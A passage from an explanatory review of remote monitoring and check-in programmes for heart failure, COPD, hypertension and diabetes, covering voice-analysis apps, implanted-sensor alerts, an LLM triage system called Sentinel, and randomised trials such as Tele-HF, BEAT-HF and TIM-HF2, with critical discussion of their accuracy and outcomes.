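Fluid in the lungs changes how a person speaks, so a daily voice recording can provide a physical measurement. HearO, a phone app from the Israeli company Cordio Medical, asks heart failure patients to say the same six phrases every day in their own language. According to Abraham and Abraham, the software breaks the recording into units of sound and compares them with a baseline from when the patient was stable. HearO is not an AI caller, because it analyzes the sound of the speech and not its meaning, but a phone check-in could in principle collect the same recording.

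The latest results come from DETECT-HF, a study of 563 patients at 46 sites in the United States, Israel and Spain, which Abraham presented in November 2026. Nobody acted on the alerts, so treatment couldn't prevent a predicted episode and make a correct alert look false. HearO gave an alert before 52 of 76 first episodes of worsening heart failure (68%), on average 24.6 days ahead. It produced 2.65 unexplained alerts per patient per year, and patients made 85% of their daily recordings.

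The study set two targets in advance. HearO met the first, which was fewer than three unexplained alerts a year. The second required the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to reach 60%, and HearO narrowly missed it at 58%. Earlier results were better but came from fewer patients. DAIC (2023), a cardiology trade magazine, reported that the app caught 44 of 58 episodes in the data used to train it and 10 of 14 in a validation group.

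A smaller German study, TIM-HF3, directly compared a different voice system with daily weighing. Patients held an "ee" sound for five seconds once a week. According to *TIM-HF3*, Erkip's summary for the Turkish cardiology society, the voice software flagged 21 of 25 admissions, compared with 9 for weight. It produced 2.62 unexplained alerts per patient per year, compared with 6.07 for weight.

The alert rates again help to interpret the sensitivity, because frequent alerts will precede some events by chance. In the study design published by the European Society of Cardiology, an alert counted as true if it came within 30 days before an event. If 6.07 weight alerts a year fell at random, about 39% of 30-day periods would contain at least one. Weight monitoring caught 36% of admissions, so it did about as well as chance. Random alerts would fall in about 19% of such periods at the voice system's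 rate, and in about 20% of 31-day periods at HearO's. Both systems did far better than that, although alerts that last for weeks would make a chance match more likely.

There are two reasons to be careful with the German figures. First, the study recorded 44 admissions, but only 25 were suitable for analysis, and Erkip notes that leaving out patients without enough recordings may have inflated the sensitivity. If the other 19 all counted as missed, the voice system would have caught 48% of admissions. Second, the typical warning came 29 days before admission, close to the 30-day limit. Some patients' voices may have been abnormal for much longer, in which case the software is identifying people in poor health more than it is detecting when they start to get worse.

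Most voice alerts would still not lead to an admission. If the average DETECT-HF patient took part for a year, there would have been about 1,500 unexplained alerts alongside the 80 episodes HearO caught, so about 5% of alerts would have been true. Abraham argues that many of the rest are useful because chest infections, kidney problems and milder heart failure also change the voice. That is plausible, but the published results don't include a count of unexplained alerts with these causes.

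### Fixed limits and personal baselines

Voice systems and the cough monitor compare each patient with their own baseline, while most weight and blood pressure rules apply the same limit to everyone. A fixed limit is easy to explain and works from the first day. But if the limit is 180, someone whose systolic pressure (the upper number) is always 190 will trigger an alert every morning, and the clinic learns nothing new after the first one. With a personal baseline, the same patient never triggers an alert, because 190 is usual for them, though still dangerous.

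Alert limits set for each patient also need updating. In the heart failure trial *Effect of Home-Based Telemonitoring Using Mobile Phone Technology on the Outcome*, false alarms came mainly from typing errors and from weight limits that staff didn't adjust quickly enough as patients' weight drifted.

HeartLogic is probably the most developed system for comparing patients with their own baseline. It uses sensors in an implanted defibrillator to track heart sounds, breathing, chest fluid, night-time heart rate and activity, and calculates each day how far these have worsened from a moving baseline. *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring* (Santini, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2020) followed 104 Italian patients for about a year and recorded 100 alerts. Doctors judged 60 of them clinically meaningful, and 43 both gave them new information and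 led to action. Five of the 16 hospital stays for heart failure came without an alert.

The 60% isn't comparable with the figures for weight or voice. In an earlier study that counted only hospital admissions, 11.3% of HeartLogic alerts were true. Santini and colleagues also counted early symptoms and any alert that led a doctor to act on the patient's heart failure. Because the doctors could see the alerts, whether an alert counted as meaningful depended partly on how they responded.

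In one of their cases, readings picked up a problem that questions about symptoms missed. A nurse phoned a 67-year-old man after an alert in January, and he reported no worsening symptoms. A week later the alert was still active, so the nurse phoned again. He still felt fine, but mentioned that he had stopped taking his diuretic at the end of December. He restarted it, and by the end of the month the readings had recovered. A daily text asking about symptoms would have missed the problem, but one asking about medicines might have caught it before the sensors did.

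Programmes that start after a hospital stay have little time to establish a patient's baseline, because the risk of going back to hospital is highest in the first weeks. HeartLogic needs 30 to 37 days of data before it produces a score. A baseline recorded in the first weeks after discharge could also make a sick patient's readings look normal.

### How Sentinel sorts a reading

A large language model could avoid some of these problems by reading the patient's record before deciding whether a number is worrying. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, called Sentinel. They are all affiliated with AnsibleHealth, the San Francisco remote monitoring company that built it. Sentinel runs on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It sorts readings that patients have already sent from a blood pressure cuff, a scale or a pulse oximeter, which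 measures blood oxygen through the fingertip, but it does not contact patients.

For every reading, Sentinel first retrieves the patient's basic details, diagnoses, medicines, hospital stays and other visits, and past readings. The LLM then decides what else to look up. In about half of cases it opened clinical notes or details of earlier phone calls, and it made more searches for readings that it went on to rate as serious. Finally it assigns one of four levels:

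- Emergency: contact the patient within 60 minutes.
- Urgent: contact the patient within 24 hours.
- Monitor: review the reading within 14 days.
- Not an issue: do nothing.

Kim and colleagues took 500 readings that 340 patients sent on a single weekday in 2026. The patients were 70 years old on average, and most had several illnesses. Three doctors and three nurse practitioners, all study authors, rated the readings on the same four levels, with three of the six rating each one. The researchers treated the majority rating as the correct answer. They dropped 33 readings on which each rater chose a different level and compared Sentinel with the majority on the other 467.

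Sentinel gave the same rating as the majority for 69.4% of readings, a less urgent one for 8.1%, and a more urgent one for 22.5%. It caught 23 of the 24 emergencies, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 80%. It also labelled 33 other readings as emergencies, so only 41% of its emergency labels matched the majority. In a separate test, the researchers ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings, and it gave the same answer every time for 83 of them.

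The researchers also ran two simpler systems on the same readings. One combined more than 20 fixed limits. The other used a personal baseline and raised an urgent alert when a reading or a sudden change was more than three standard deviations from what was typical for that patient over the previous 30 days. The table groups emergency and urgent readings together as "needing action".

| System | Caught, of 104 readings needing action | Flagged, of 363 other readings | Alerts that were correct |
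|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 102 | 148 | 41% |
| Personal baseline | 19 | 22 | 46% |
| Sentinel | 92 | 52 | 64% |

Sentinel gave about a third as many false alerts as the fixed limits, but it missed 12 readings that needed action, compared with two for the fixed limits. Whether fewer false alerts justify the ten extra misses depends on how dangerous those misses were and how many alerts staff can handle before they start ignoring them. The fixed limits had no emergency level, so they flagged all 24 emergencies without distinguishing them from 226 other alerts.

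The personal baseline was a weak comparison because it rated any patient with fewer than ten earlier readings as "not an issue" and treated long-standing high blood pressure as normal. Its 18% sensitivity also can't be compared with HearO's 68%, because HearO was tested on predicting a future episode and the baseline was tested on matching clinicians' judgments about whether a reading needed attention now.

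### What the same accuracy would mean for 1,000 patients

In Sentinel's test, 64% of alerts were correct partly because 22% of the readings needed action. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 patients in a week and, as in the earlier example, only 10 are getting worse. This 1% rate is invented for illustration and may be too high, since about 0.9% of two-week periods ended in an admission in the study by Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues.

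With Sentinel's 88.5% sensitivity and 85.7% specificity, the clinic would catch about 9 of the 10. It would also get about 142 false alerts from the 990 patients who are fine, so only about 6% of alerts would be true. If specificity rose to 95%, false alerts would fall to about 50, and about 15% of alerts would be true. If sensitivity rose to 100% instead, the clinic would catch all 10, but only about 7% of alerts would be true. With the accuracy of the fixed limits, the clinic would get about 404 false alerts instead of 142.

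A system in which 6% of alerts are true could still be worth having if each alert leads to a two-minute phone call, but it would be much harder to justify if each led to an urgent appointment or a change of medicine. The calculation assumes one check per patient per week. Daily readings would give each healthy patient seven chances a week to trigger a false alert.

### Sentinel and the clinicians

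Kim and colleagues also compared Sentinel with each clinician, using readings on which the other two reviewers agreed. Sentinel rated 97.5% of emergencies as emergencies, and the clinicians together rated 60% that way. For all readings needing action, the figures were 90.9% and 69.5%. One nurse practitioner did better than Sentinel on this second measure, catching 20 of 21 readings needing action while Sentinel caught 19 of the same 21, although the researchers write that Sentinel beat every clinician on both measures.

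That nurse practitioner labelled only one of eight emergencies as an emergency but missed just one of the 21 readings, so at least six of the other seven emergencies must have been rated "urgent". Those patients would have had a call within a day instead of within an hour. That delay could be serious, but it is different from overlooking them, and the 60% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

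The clinicians also had a different task from Sentinel's. They saw a prepared summary with charts, diagnoses, notes and recent calls, and typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on a reading. Sentinel searched the records itself and took about a minute and a half. Clinicians responsible for a real patient might have looked for longer or made a phone call.

Sentinel's rating was sometimes right when it differed from the majority's. An 87-year-old woman who had left hospital the day before sent in a weight of 72 kg, and most reviewers saw no issue. Sentinel rated the reading urgent because she had gained more than 5 kg in about two days. Of two doctors who later reviewed the case, one rated it urgent and the other rated it an emergency. An ordinary weight rule would also have flagged a gain of that size. In other cases, Sentinel flagged a normal reading, such as a blood pressure of 121/75,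 because the patient's earlier readings had varied widely.

The same two doctors reviewed the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority and, after discussion, judged that none was a clear case of over-triage. But they could see Sentinel's reasoning during the review, which may have swayed them. Kim and colleagues report no similar review of the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated too low.

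The larger difficulty is that the majority vote may be wrong about the patient. All three reviewers agreed on only 43% of readings, and when the clinicians rated the same reading again, they matched their own earlier answer about three-quarters of the time. The study was retrospective, and nobody checked what happened to the patients afterwards. The majority may have dismissed readings that came shortly before a hospital admission, or called readings urgent when no crisis followed. The results show how closely Sentinel agrees with clinicians, but not whether it gives warning before a crisis or whether acting on its alerts helps patients. Kim and colleagues plan to compare patients monitored by Sentinel with earlier patients, a weaker design than a randomised trial because other aspects of care may have changed in the meantime.

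## Do check-ins prevent hospital stays and deaths?

A warning from a check-in can prevent a hospital stay only if someone treats the problem in time. To test whether check-in programmes reduce hospital stays and deaths, researchers compare patients who get check-ins with similar patients who don't. The University of Pennsylvania's health system has made this comparison twice for its texting programme, and the second result contradicted the first.

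### The Pennsylvania texts, tested twice

Bressman and colleagues evaluated the first version, from 2021, by comparing the practice that used it with a second practice one floor away, where patients got only the usual phone call from a nurse. They measured how each practice's results changed once the texts began, a method called difference-in-differences.

The share of discharges followed by an emergency visit or another hospital stay within 30 days fell from 20.3% to 16.5% in the texting practice and rose from 15.2% to 19.8% in the comparison practice. After adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the odds of returning were 41% lower with the texts.

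More than half of that apparent benefit came from a rise in the rate at the practice that sent no texts. The rate there rose by 4.6 percentage points, while the rate at the texting practice fell by 3.8. The estimate depends on the assumption that the texting practice would have seen the same rise without the texts, but the study doesn't explain why the other practice got worse. The texting practice also started with the higher rate, and some of its fall may have happened without the texts, because an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one.

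When Bressman and colleagues repeated the analysis with five more comparison practices, the estimated reduction shrank from 41% to 33%. The estimated reduction in readmissions alone shrank from 55% to 30% and was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

The later randomised trial, with 4,736 patients, avoided most of these problems. According to *Automated Text Message-Based Program and Use of Acute Health Care Resources*, 23.9% of the texted patients returned within 30 days, compared with 23.4% of the others. The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.13, so the data fit reasonably well with any true effect from an 8% reduction to a 13% increase. If the texts had really cut the odds by 41%, about 15% of the texted patients would have returned.

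Patients used the programme, and 41.9% of those assigned to the texts, nearly 1,000 people, reported a need. But either these needs weren't what put people in hospital, or the practice's response didn't change the outcome.

In 2021 patients got the texts in addition to the nurse's call, but the trial's abstract mentions a call only for the comparison group. If the texted patients got no call, the texts did about as well as a nurse's call and could save staff a lot of time, though they didn't keep more people out of hospital.

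A hospital that reports only its own results before and after launching a programme has even weaker evidence than Bressman and colleagues had. Programmes often enrol people just after a hospital stay, when the risk of readmission is highest, so admissions will fall over the following months with or without the texts.

Another problem is that people who volunteer for a programme may differ from those who don't. *Implementation and Impact of Postdischarge Support of Cardiovascular Patients Using Text Messages* describes an Australian programme that texted health education to heart patients who opted in. Participants had about 10% fewer hospital admissions and emergency visits than people who got usual care, but they also had fewer of some other illnesses. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a difference, but they don't claim that the texts caused it. People who sign up for health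 advice may also be more likely to take their medicines, and hospital records rarely show whether patients do.

### Two large American trials

Most of the randomised evidence on hospital stays and deaths concerns heart failure. In a 2010 review, Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, concluded that telemonitoring substantially reduced deaths and cut heart failure admissions by 21%. But many of the trials were small, and their quality varied.

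Tele-HF was the first big American test. In *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*, Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,653 people at 33 cardiology practices who had been in hospital for heart failure within the previous 30 days. Half got usual care. The others were told to phone an automated line every day and report their weight and symptoms by keypad. The check-in was scripted, but the software rang patients only if they missed two days in a row.

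Certain answers triggered alerts, which staff at the patient's own practice reviewed every weekday except holidays. Staff had to contact the patient and record what they did. If they left no record, the central research team followed up with the practice. The system generated 29,163 alerts in six months, or about 35 for each patient in the monitored group.

The monitoring made no measurable difference. Within 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients and 51.5% of the others had died or gone back to hospital. The confidence interval makes a reduction of more than about 4 percentage points unlikely. Death rates were also similar, at 11.1% for the monitored patients and 11.4% for the others.

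One possible reason is that patients stopped calling. About 14% never called. Among the rest, the share who called at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% in the last, or about 47% of everyone assigned to the system. This happened even though the researchers had picked enthusiastic practices, paid them, given scales and phones to patients who needed them, and had staff contact those who stopped calling. Patients at an ordinary clinic would probably call less often. A programme that needs more commitment than these patients showed is unlikely to prevent many admissions in everyday use.

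The same research group had earlier seen a large drop in readmissions in a small, single-site trial. That programme depended on one highly skilled and motivated nurse, and the group ran Tele-HF partly to find out whether an automated system could do as well without such a nurse.

BEAT-HF was designed to fix the weaknesses of Tele-HF. Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*, enrolled 1,437 people aged 50 or over at six academic medical centres in California. Before patients in the monitored group left hospital, a nurse taught them about heart failure. At home, devices sent in their weight, blood pressure, heart rate and answers to three symptom questions every day. Nurses also made up to nine coaching calls to each patient over six months.

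The nurses worked in a call centre separate from the practices treating the patients. When a reading crossed a limit, they phoned the patient to find out why. If they were worried, they encouraged the patient to contact a doctor and notified the doctor themselves, or told the patient to go to an emergency department. Within 180 days, 50.8% of the monitored patients and 49.2% of the others went back to hospital.

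In a secondary result, 3.4% of the monitored patients died in the first 30 days, compared with 5.4% of the others, a statistically significant difference after adjustment. But the researchers found that the difference came from deaths in hospital after randomisation, so home monitoring probably had little to do with it. By 180 days the figures were 14.0% and 15.8%, a gap that chance could explain. The article's text also reports better quality of life in the monitored group, although its table shows a better score for usual care.

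Several other trials also found no benefit. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* lists two, WISH and OSICAT, which both collected weights and symptoms from patients at home, with OSICAT adding personalised education. HCPLive's *Heart Failure Outcomes After Discharge Saw No Improvement with Remote Monitoring* reports that a third trial, EMPOWER, offered patients financial incentives and monitored their weight and whether they took their diuretics, but did not reduce readmissions or deaths.

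### A round-the-clock centre in Germany

The best-known positive trial followed an unsuccessful German one called TIM-HF. Between 2008 and 2010, TIM-HF connected heart failure patients to a centre staffed day and night by specialists and nurses. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* reports that this support had no clear effect on deaths over an average of 21.5 months.

The researchers then looked for groups of patients who might have benefited, and found a promising one: patients who had recently been in hospital and did not have major depression. Such findings are often flukes, because if researchers divide patients in enough ways, some group will do well by luck. The researchers therefore tested this one in a second trial, TIM-HF2, which enrolled only such patients.

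*Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) analysed data from 1,538 people across Germany. Every day, patients in the monitored group sent a monitoring centre their weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm and blood oxygen, and rated their own health from one to five, which was the nearest thing to a check-in question. A nurse also interviewed each patient by phone once a month, and a blood test every three months helped staff decide who was at high risk.

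Doctors at the centre, in Berlin's Charité hospital, could change a patient's medicines, arrange a home visit from a doctor or admit them to hospital at any hour. If someone's readings didn't arrive, staff got in touch within 24 hours. The follow-up seems to have worked, since 97% of patients sent at least 70% of their daily readings.

The main outcome was "days lost", which counts days spent in unplanned hospital stays for heart and circulation problems. If a patient died from any cause, every remaining day of the planned follow-up also counted as lost. Monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days a year, and the others lost 24.2.

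Most of that gain came from people living longer. The monitored group had 61 deaths and the other group had 89, a 30% lower death rate with monitoring. Monitored patients spent only about two fewer days a year in hospital for heart and circulation problems, a difference that could have been chance. Healio (2018) described the full 17.8 and 24.2 days as time lost to hospital admissions, which makes the programme look much better at preventing hospital stays than it was.

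The centre itself also sent some patients to hospital. Koehler and colleagues speculate that these early admissions prevented longer ones. If so, counting days in hospital is fairer than counting admissions, which could make a good monitoring programme look useless.

The evidence from TIM-HF2 is weaker than the 30% figure suggests. The result for days lost was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and in a second analysis of deaths the confidence interval ran from a 46% reduction to a 2% increase. The researchers also left out 25 people who were assigned to monitoring but never started it. Nobody in the usual-care group could be excluded for that reason, so if those 25 were frailer than average, leaving them out would have made the programme look more effective than it was.

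After a year the monitoring stopped, and the researchers followed both groups for another year using health insurance records. *Mortality and morbidity 1 year after stopping a remote patient management intervention* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2019) found no significant difference between the groups in that second year. Patients who had been monitored lost 5.95% of their days, and the others lost 6.64%. There were 60 deaths in one group and 65 in the other.

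The simplest explanation is that monitoring protects people only while it continues. Another possibility is that it kept some very sick people alive through the first year. The monitored group would then have started the second year in worse health than the comparison group, which could hide a lasting benefit. The trial was too small to show which explanation is right. Over both years combined, the monitored group still lost fewer days, 9.28% against 11.78%.

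If the monitoring has to continue, the cost will continue too. *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a summary from NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, calls the results persuasive but says that a service with this much input from doctors and specialist nurses is likely to be expensive. It also warns that the patients may have been unusually motivated.

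### Changing the medicines

If earlier programmes failed because of delays between an alert and treatment, software that changes the dose itself should do better. A Brazilian trial, MESSAGE-HF, tested this (Rohde, Rover and colleagues, 2023, *Multifaceted Strategy Based on Automated Text Messaging*). It enrolled 699 people at 30 heart failure clinics within 30 days of a hospital admission. In all of them, the heart's main pumping chamber pushed out less than 40% of its blood with each beat.

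Half of the patients got four texts a day for the first month and fewer after that. Some texts taught patients about their illness, and others asked about signs and symptoms. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Automated Text Messaging After HF Hospitalization* (2023), the answers could trigger an automatic change in the patient's diuretic dose or a phone call from the care team.

The main outcome was the level of NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. Over six months it fell by roughly half in both groups, from 2,593 to 1,313 picograms per millilitre in the texted group and from 2,396 to 1,319 in the usual-care group. The fall in the texted group is therefore not enough to show that the texts helped. Levels presumably fell in both groups because people tend to recover after a hospital stay and their doctors adjust their treatment.

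Rohde and colleagues also compared every texted patient with every patient in the other group, which made 122,144 pairs. They compared each pair first on the most serious events, such as deaths, and used NT-proBNP only when those events didn't separate the two patients. The texted patient did better in 40.8% of pairs and worse in 39.3%, so the two groups did about equally well. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

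Patients who received the texts reported looking after themselves better, but neither of the trial's main clinical measures improved. The self-care result may explain the hopeful headline of Dillard (2023), *Automated Text Messages May Benefit Patients Following Hospitalization Due to HF*.

Diuretics relieve congestion, but other medicines do more to keep people with heart failure alive, and many patients never get all of them. TIME-HF, an Indian trial whose results the European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced in August, concentrated on those medicines. The researchers randomly assigned 22 centres with 1,507 patients in total to either usual care or a programme run by trained nurses who worked closely with doctors. Patients logged warning signs and symptoms in a mobile app, which the nurses used to decide on follow-up. The nurses also counselled patients on taking their medicines and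 changing their habits.

After two years, 37.3% of patients in the nurse-led programme were taking all four recommended types of medicine, compared with 22.1% in usual care. Deaths were 22% lower. The probability of surviving two years without a hospital stay was 84.0% with the programme and 79.4% without it.

These are impressive results for a fairly cheap programme, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the app itself. The programme also included nurses, education and better use of medicines, any of which could explain the benefit. The trial assigned whole centres rather than individual patients, which makes its results less precise than the number of patients suggests. With 11 centres in each group, a few unusually good ones in one group could have affected the result.

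### COPD and the pooled results

*Effectiveness of telemonitoring integrated into existing clinical services* (Pinnock, Hanley and colleagues, 2013) reports a Scottish COPD trial that separates monitoring from the care around it much better. The trial enrolled 256 people who had been in hospital with COPD in the previous year. Both groups had access to the same clinical services and education about managing their illness. One group also used a touch screen at home to report their symptoms and blood oxygen every day, and clinical staff reviewed the results.

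In the trial by Pinnock and colleagues, monitored patients went back to hospital about as soon as the others. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events happen in two groups, was 0.98, where 1 means no difference. The confidence interval was wide (0.66 to 1.44). Pinnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits in earlier trials may have come from better clinical care rather than from monitoring. *Telehealth interventions* (Janjua, Carter and colleagues, 2021), a later Cochrane review of 29 COPD trials, likewise found little or no clear benefit from adding remote monitoring to usual care, though much of the evidence was weak.

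Pooled results for heart failure are more favourable. Koehler and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 17 telemonitoring trials, in which monitored patients had 30% fewer heart failure admissions and 20% fewer deaths. A later review, *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, covered 32 randomised trials with 13,294 patients. It found inconsistent effects on deaths and little sign of an overall effect on readmissions.

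These trials tested different things, which makes a meta-analysis, which combines trials into one average, less useful. Tele-HF tested a keypad questionnaire and TIM-HF2 tested a 24-hour team of doctors, so an average that includes both describes neither well. Small trials also distort the average, because journals are more likely to publish them if they show a benefit. Chaudhry and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2010, when their large trial failed to find the benefits that the earlier Cochrane review had reported.

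Professional bodies have been cautious. In 2018 the Heart Failure Society of America advised against routine use of external monitoring devices. Its European counterpart said doctors could consider home monitoring if it resembled the TIM-HF2 programme.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Patients | Who responded to alerts or symptoms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | 1,653 | The patient's own cardiology practice, on weekdays | No difference |
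| BEAT-HF | 1,437 | Call-centre nurses, who contacted the patient's doctors | No difference |
| TIM-HF2 | 1,538 | Specialist doctors and nurses, day and night | 6.4 fewer days lost per year |
| MESSAGE-HF | 699 | Software that could change a diuretic dose, and clinic staff | No difference |
| TIME-HF | 1,507 | Trained nurses working with the patient's doctors | More patients alive and out of hospital |

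Check-ins seem to have failed in the sickest groups. In the usual-care groups, 11.4% of Tele-HF patients and 15.8% of BEAT-HF patients died within six months, whereas about 12% of TIM-HF2 patients died in roughly a year. Very sick people may get worse too quickly for a daily reading to help, or go to hospital for problems that a heart failure questionnaire can't detect. Of the 407 monitored Tele-HF patients who went back to hospital, 180 had no readmission for heart failure.

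But other evidence points the opposite way. *Testing the Feasibility of Sensor-Based Home Health Monitoring (TEC4Home)* cites a meta-analysis in which the people who benefited most had left hospital within the past 28 days, when patients are usually at highest risk. Tele-HF enrolled people at about that stage and found no benefit. Severity may matter, but it doesn't consistently separate the trials that found a benefit from those that didn't.

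TIM-HF2 patients sent far more of their readings than patients in the American trials did. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care* treats the link between compliance and better outcomes in BEAT-HF as evidence that compliance helps patients. But the link could also arise because patients stop reporting when they get sicker, as Haynes and colleagues suggested. Ong and colleagues point out that the first German trial had high compliance and still found no significant benefit.

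The speed of the response could easily matter, because there are only a few days between the first signs of trouble and a hospital stay. Tele-HF practices didn't review alerts at weekends, while TIM-HF2 had doctors on duty all the time. But the first German trial also had a 24-hour centre, and the system in MESSAGE-HF could change a dose without waiting for anyone. The results of these two trials suggest that a fast response isn't enough, though it may be necessary.

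Acting on an alert doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In the ALLEVIATE-HF trial, nurses led the response to alerts from a medical device. HealthDay's *Device-Driven Nurse-Led Intervention Safe but Neutral for Heart Failure Outcomes* reports that heart failure events and deaths from heart disease were 43% more frequent in the nurse-led group, although the difference could be due to chance.

TIM-HF2 doctors could change prescriptions themselves, while BEAT-HF nurses had to go through the patient's own doctors. Koehler and colleagues think that much of the benefit in TIM-HF2 came from raising long-term medicines to the recommended doses and adjusting diuretics promptly. TIME-HF fits this explanation, because more of its patients ended up on all the recommended medicines.

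Tele-HF fits this pattern less easily. The cardiologists who dealt with its alerts were already treating those patients and could change their medicines. They did so, but the researchers kept no systematic record of how often or how quickly. MESSAGE-HF could adjust only diuretics automatically, which may be one reason it had less effect than programmes that reviewed a patient's whole treatment. That explanation seems too simple for TIM-HF2, though. When the trial began, 92% of its patients were already taking beta blockers, one of the main long-term medicines, so its doctors had more room to adjust doses than to add missing drugs.

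A programme has less to add where ordinary care is already good. The BEAT-HF hospitals faced financial penalties for high readmission rates and were already trying to reduce them. Their usual care included thorough education before discharge and often a follow-up call. In TIME-HF, fewer than a quarter of usual-care patients were taking all four medicines after two years, so nurses had plenty of room to improve treatment. This may explain much of the difference between the results in California and India, but it doesn't explain why a German programme helped patients who were already getting fairly good treatment.

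Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. If researchers ran 32 trials of a useless programme, on average about one would show a statistically significant benefit (32 × 2.5% = 0.8). TIM-HF2 only just reached significance, so its result could be a false positive. TIME-HF also found fewer deaths, which makes chance a less likely explanation for programmes with a lot of human care, but it tested a different programme in a different country. Nobody has repeated TIM-HF2 with the same kind of patients and the same kind of centre.

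Better treatment decisions seem to me the most convincing explanation, with chance close behind.

### The questions and the care around them

Trials that compare a whole programme with usual care can't show which part of it worked. *What is the impact of systems of care for heart failure* describes an early trial by Cleland and colleagues that came closer by comparing telemonitoring, regular phone calls from a nurse, and usual care. After a year, 29% of patients with telemonitoring had died, compared with 27% of those who got the calls and 45% of those in usual care. The home readings seem to have added nothing to what a nurse could do by phone. Without the phone group, home monitoring would have appeared to account for the large difference in deaths.

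## Do check-ins improve blood pressure, blood sugar and symptoms?

Blood pressure, blood sugar and symptoms should be easier for check-ins to change than hospital admissions. Patients can measure or report them every day or week, so clinicians soon find out whether a treatment is working. Doctors also usually know in advance how to respond, so a single message can lead straight to a change in treatment. For example, they raise the insulin dose by a set amount if fasting blood sugar is too high, or prescribe an anti-nausea drug if chemotherapy makes a patient sick. But a heart failure patient who reports more breathlessness could have fluid on the lungs, a chest infection or an irregular heartbeat, and someone has to find out which.

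These outcomes are also easier to study than hospital admissions. Researchers can measure every patient's blood pressure at the end of a trial, but only some patients go into hospital, so detecting an effect on blood pressure takes fewer people. But lower blood pressure matters mainly because it prevents strokes and heart attacks years later, which a six-month trial is too short to measure. Symptoms matter in themselves, but patients who know they are getting extra attention may report feeling better because of it.

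### Weekly texts for high blood pressure

The University of Pennsylvania's health system, which had texted patients after hospital stays, also tried texting people with high blood pressure. *Automated Text Message–Based Program to Improve Uncontrolled Blood Pressure in Primary Care* (Bressman, Profka and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned 300 patients to usual care alone or usual care plus a six-month texting programme called BP Pal. All were taking at least one blood pressure medicine and had two readings above 140/90 in the past year.

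Patients who accepted got a blood pressure cuff by post and a text every Tuesday asking for a reading. If the reading was out of range, the software asked for another. If that was also out of range, it alerted a nurse, who read alerts during business hours. The nurse and a colleague also reviewed patients' trends every week and could change their medicines.

After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 14.7 mmHg in the texted group and 10.9 in the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Only 99 of the 300 patients attended the final check and are included in those figures, even though Bressman and colleagues offered $95 for coming. When they added readings from ordinary clinic visits, for a total of 195 patients, the falls were 13.4 in the texted group and 13.3 in the usual-care group. When they estimated the missing values for everyone else, pressure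 fell slightly more in the usual-care group.

The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. Given the confidence intervals for the 195 patients, the texts could have lowered or raised blood pressure by up to about 6 mmHg. That range includes the average benefit of 4 mmHg that an earlier meta-analysis found for app-based programmes.

Much of the fall in both groups was probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high readings to be followed by lower ones. Among the texted patients who sent at least two readings, the average was 153 at the clinic before the trial, 137 at the first home reading and 131 at the last, so most of the drop came before the programme could have had any effect. Pressure is often lower at home than at a clinic, but Bressman and colleagues say the 16-point gap here was larger than usual. Without a comparison group, a health system could have credited the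 programme with the full 22-point drop.

The programme also changed treatment very little. Patients in the texted group averaged 0.81 medicine changes, compared with 0.57 in usual care, or about one extra change for every four patients. One reason is that only 86 of the 150 patients assigned to the texts ever sent a reading, and clinicians had data for 42% of the possible patient-weeks. The researchers did not have to ask for consent first, so these figures are probably close to what an ordinary clinic would get.

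A British trial, TASMINH4, tested home blood pressure readings with and without texting. *How often should self-monitoring of blood pressure be repeated?* describes its three groups of about 390 patients each. In the first, family doctors adjusted medicines using clinic readings as usual. In the second, patients measured their blood pressure at home and used a colour chart to interpret it. Patients in the third group also measured at home but texted in their readings, and software alerted them when they needed to contact their surgery. *The importance of experience* reports that home readings helped doctors adjust medicines whether or not patients texted them, which suggests that texting added little.

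Doctors and patients can also agree in advance how to respond to readings. *A Self-Management Approach to Managing Hypertension Associated with CKD*, a feasibility trial published in July 2026, tested this in people with chronic kidney disease. Each patient agreed a sequence of medicine changes with a doctor, then measured their blood pressure daily for one week a month and colour-coded the results. Patients with four or more amber or red readings in two consecutive months were to contact the research team to move to the next step. According to the article, this approach improved blood pressure control in earlier randomised trials in primary care. It needs only a cuff, a paper diary and a plan, although software could send the reminders and count the amber and red readings.

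### Insulin doses from a smart speaker

Many people with type 2 diabetes take one daily dose of long-acting, or basal, insulin. The right dose differs from person to person, so doctors start low and raise it in steps. If they raise it only at clinic visits every three to six months, finding the right dose can take a very long time. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, tested an app on an Amazon smart speaker that could change the dose between visits.

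The patient's clinician used a website to set a starting dose, a target range for fasting blood sugar and rules for changing the dose. Each day the patient measured their blood sugar and told the speaker they wanted to check in. The app asked for the reading and whether they had taken their insulin, applied the clinician's rules to the answers, and told them what dose to take. For example, a rule might add two units if the last three readings averaged above the target range. The next day's reading showed how the patient had responded. Each conversation took about two minutes.

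The AI only handled the speech. Fixed rules based on medical guidelines set the dose, and the app did not use an LLM. Patients also had to start the conversation, so the app differs slightly from check-ins that software starts.

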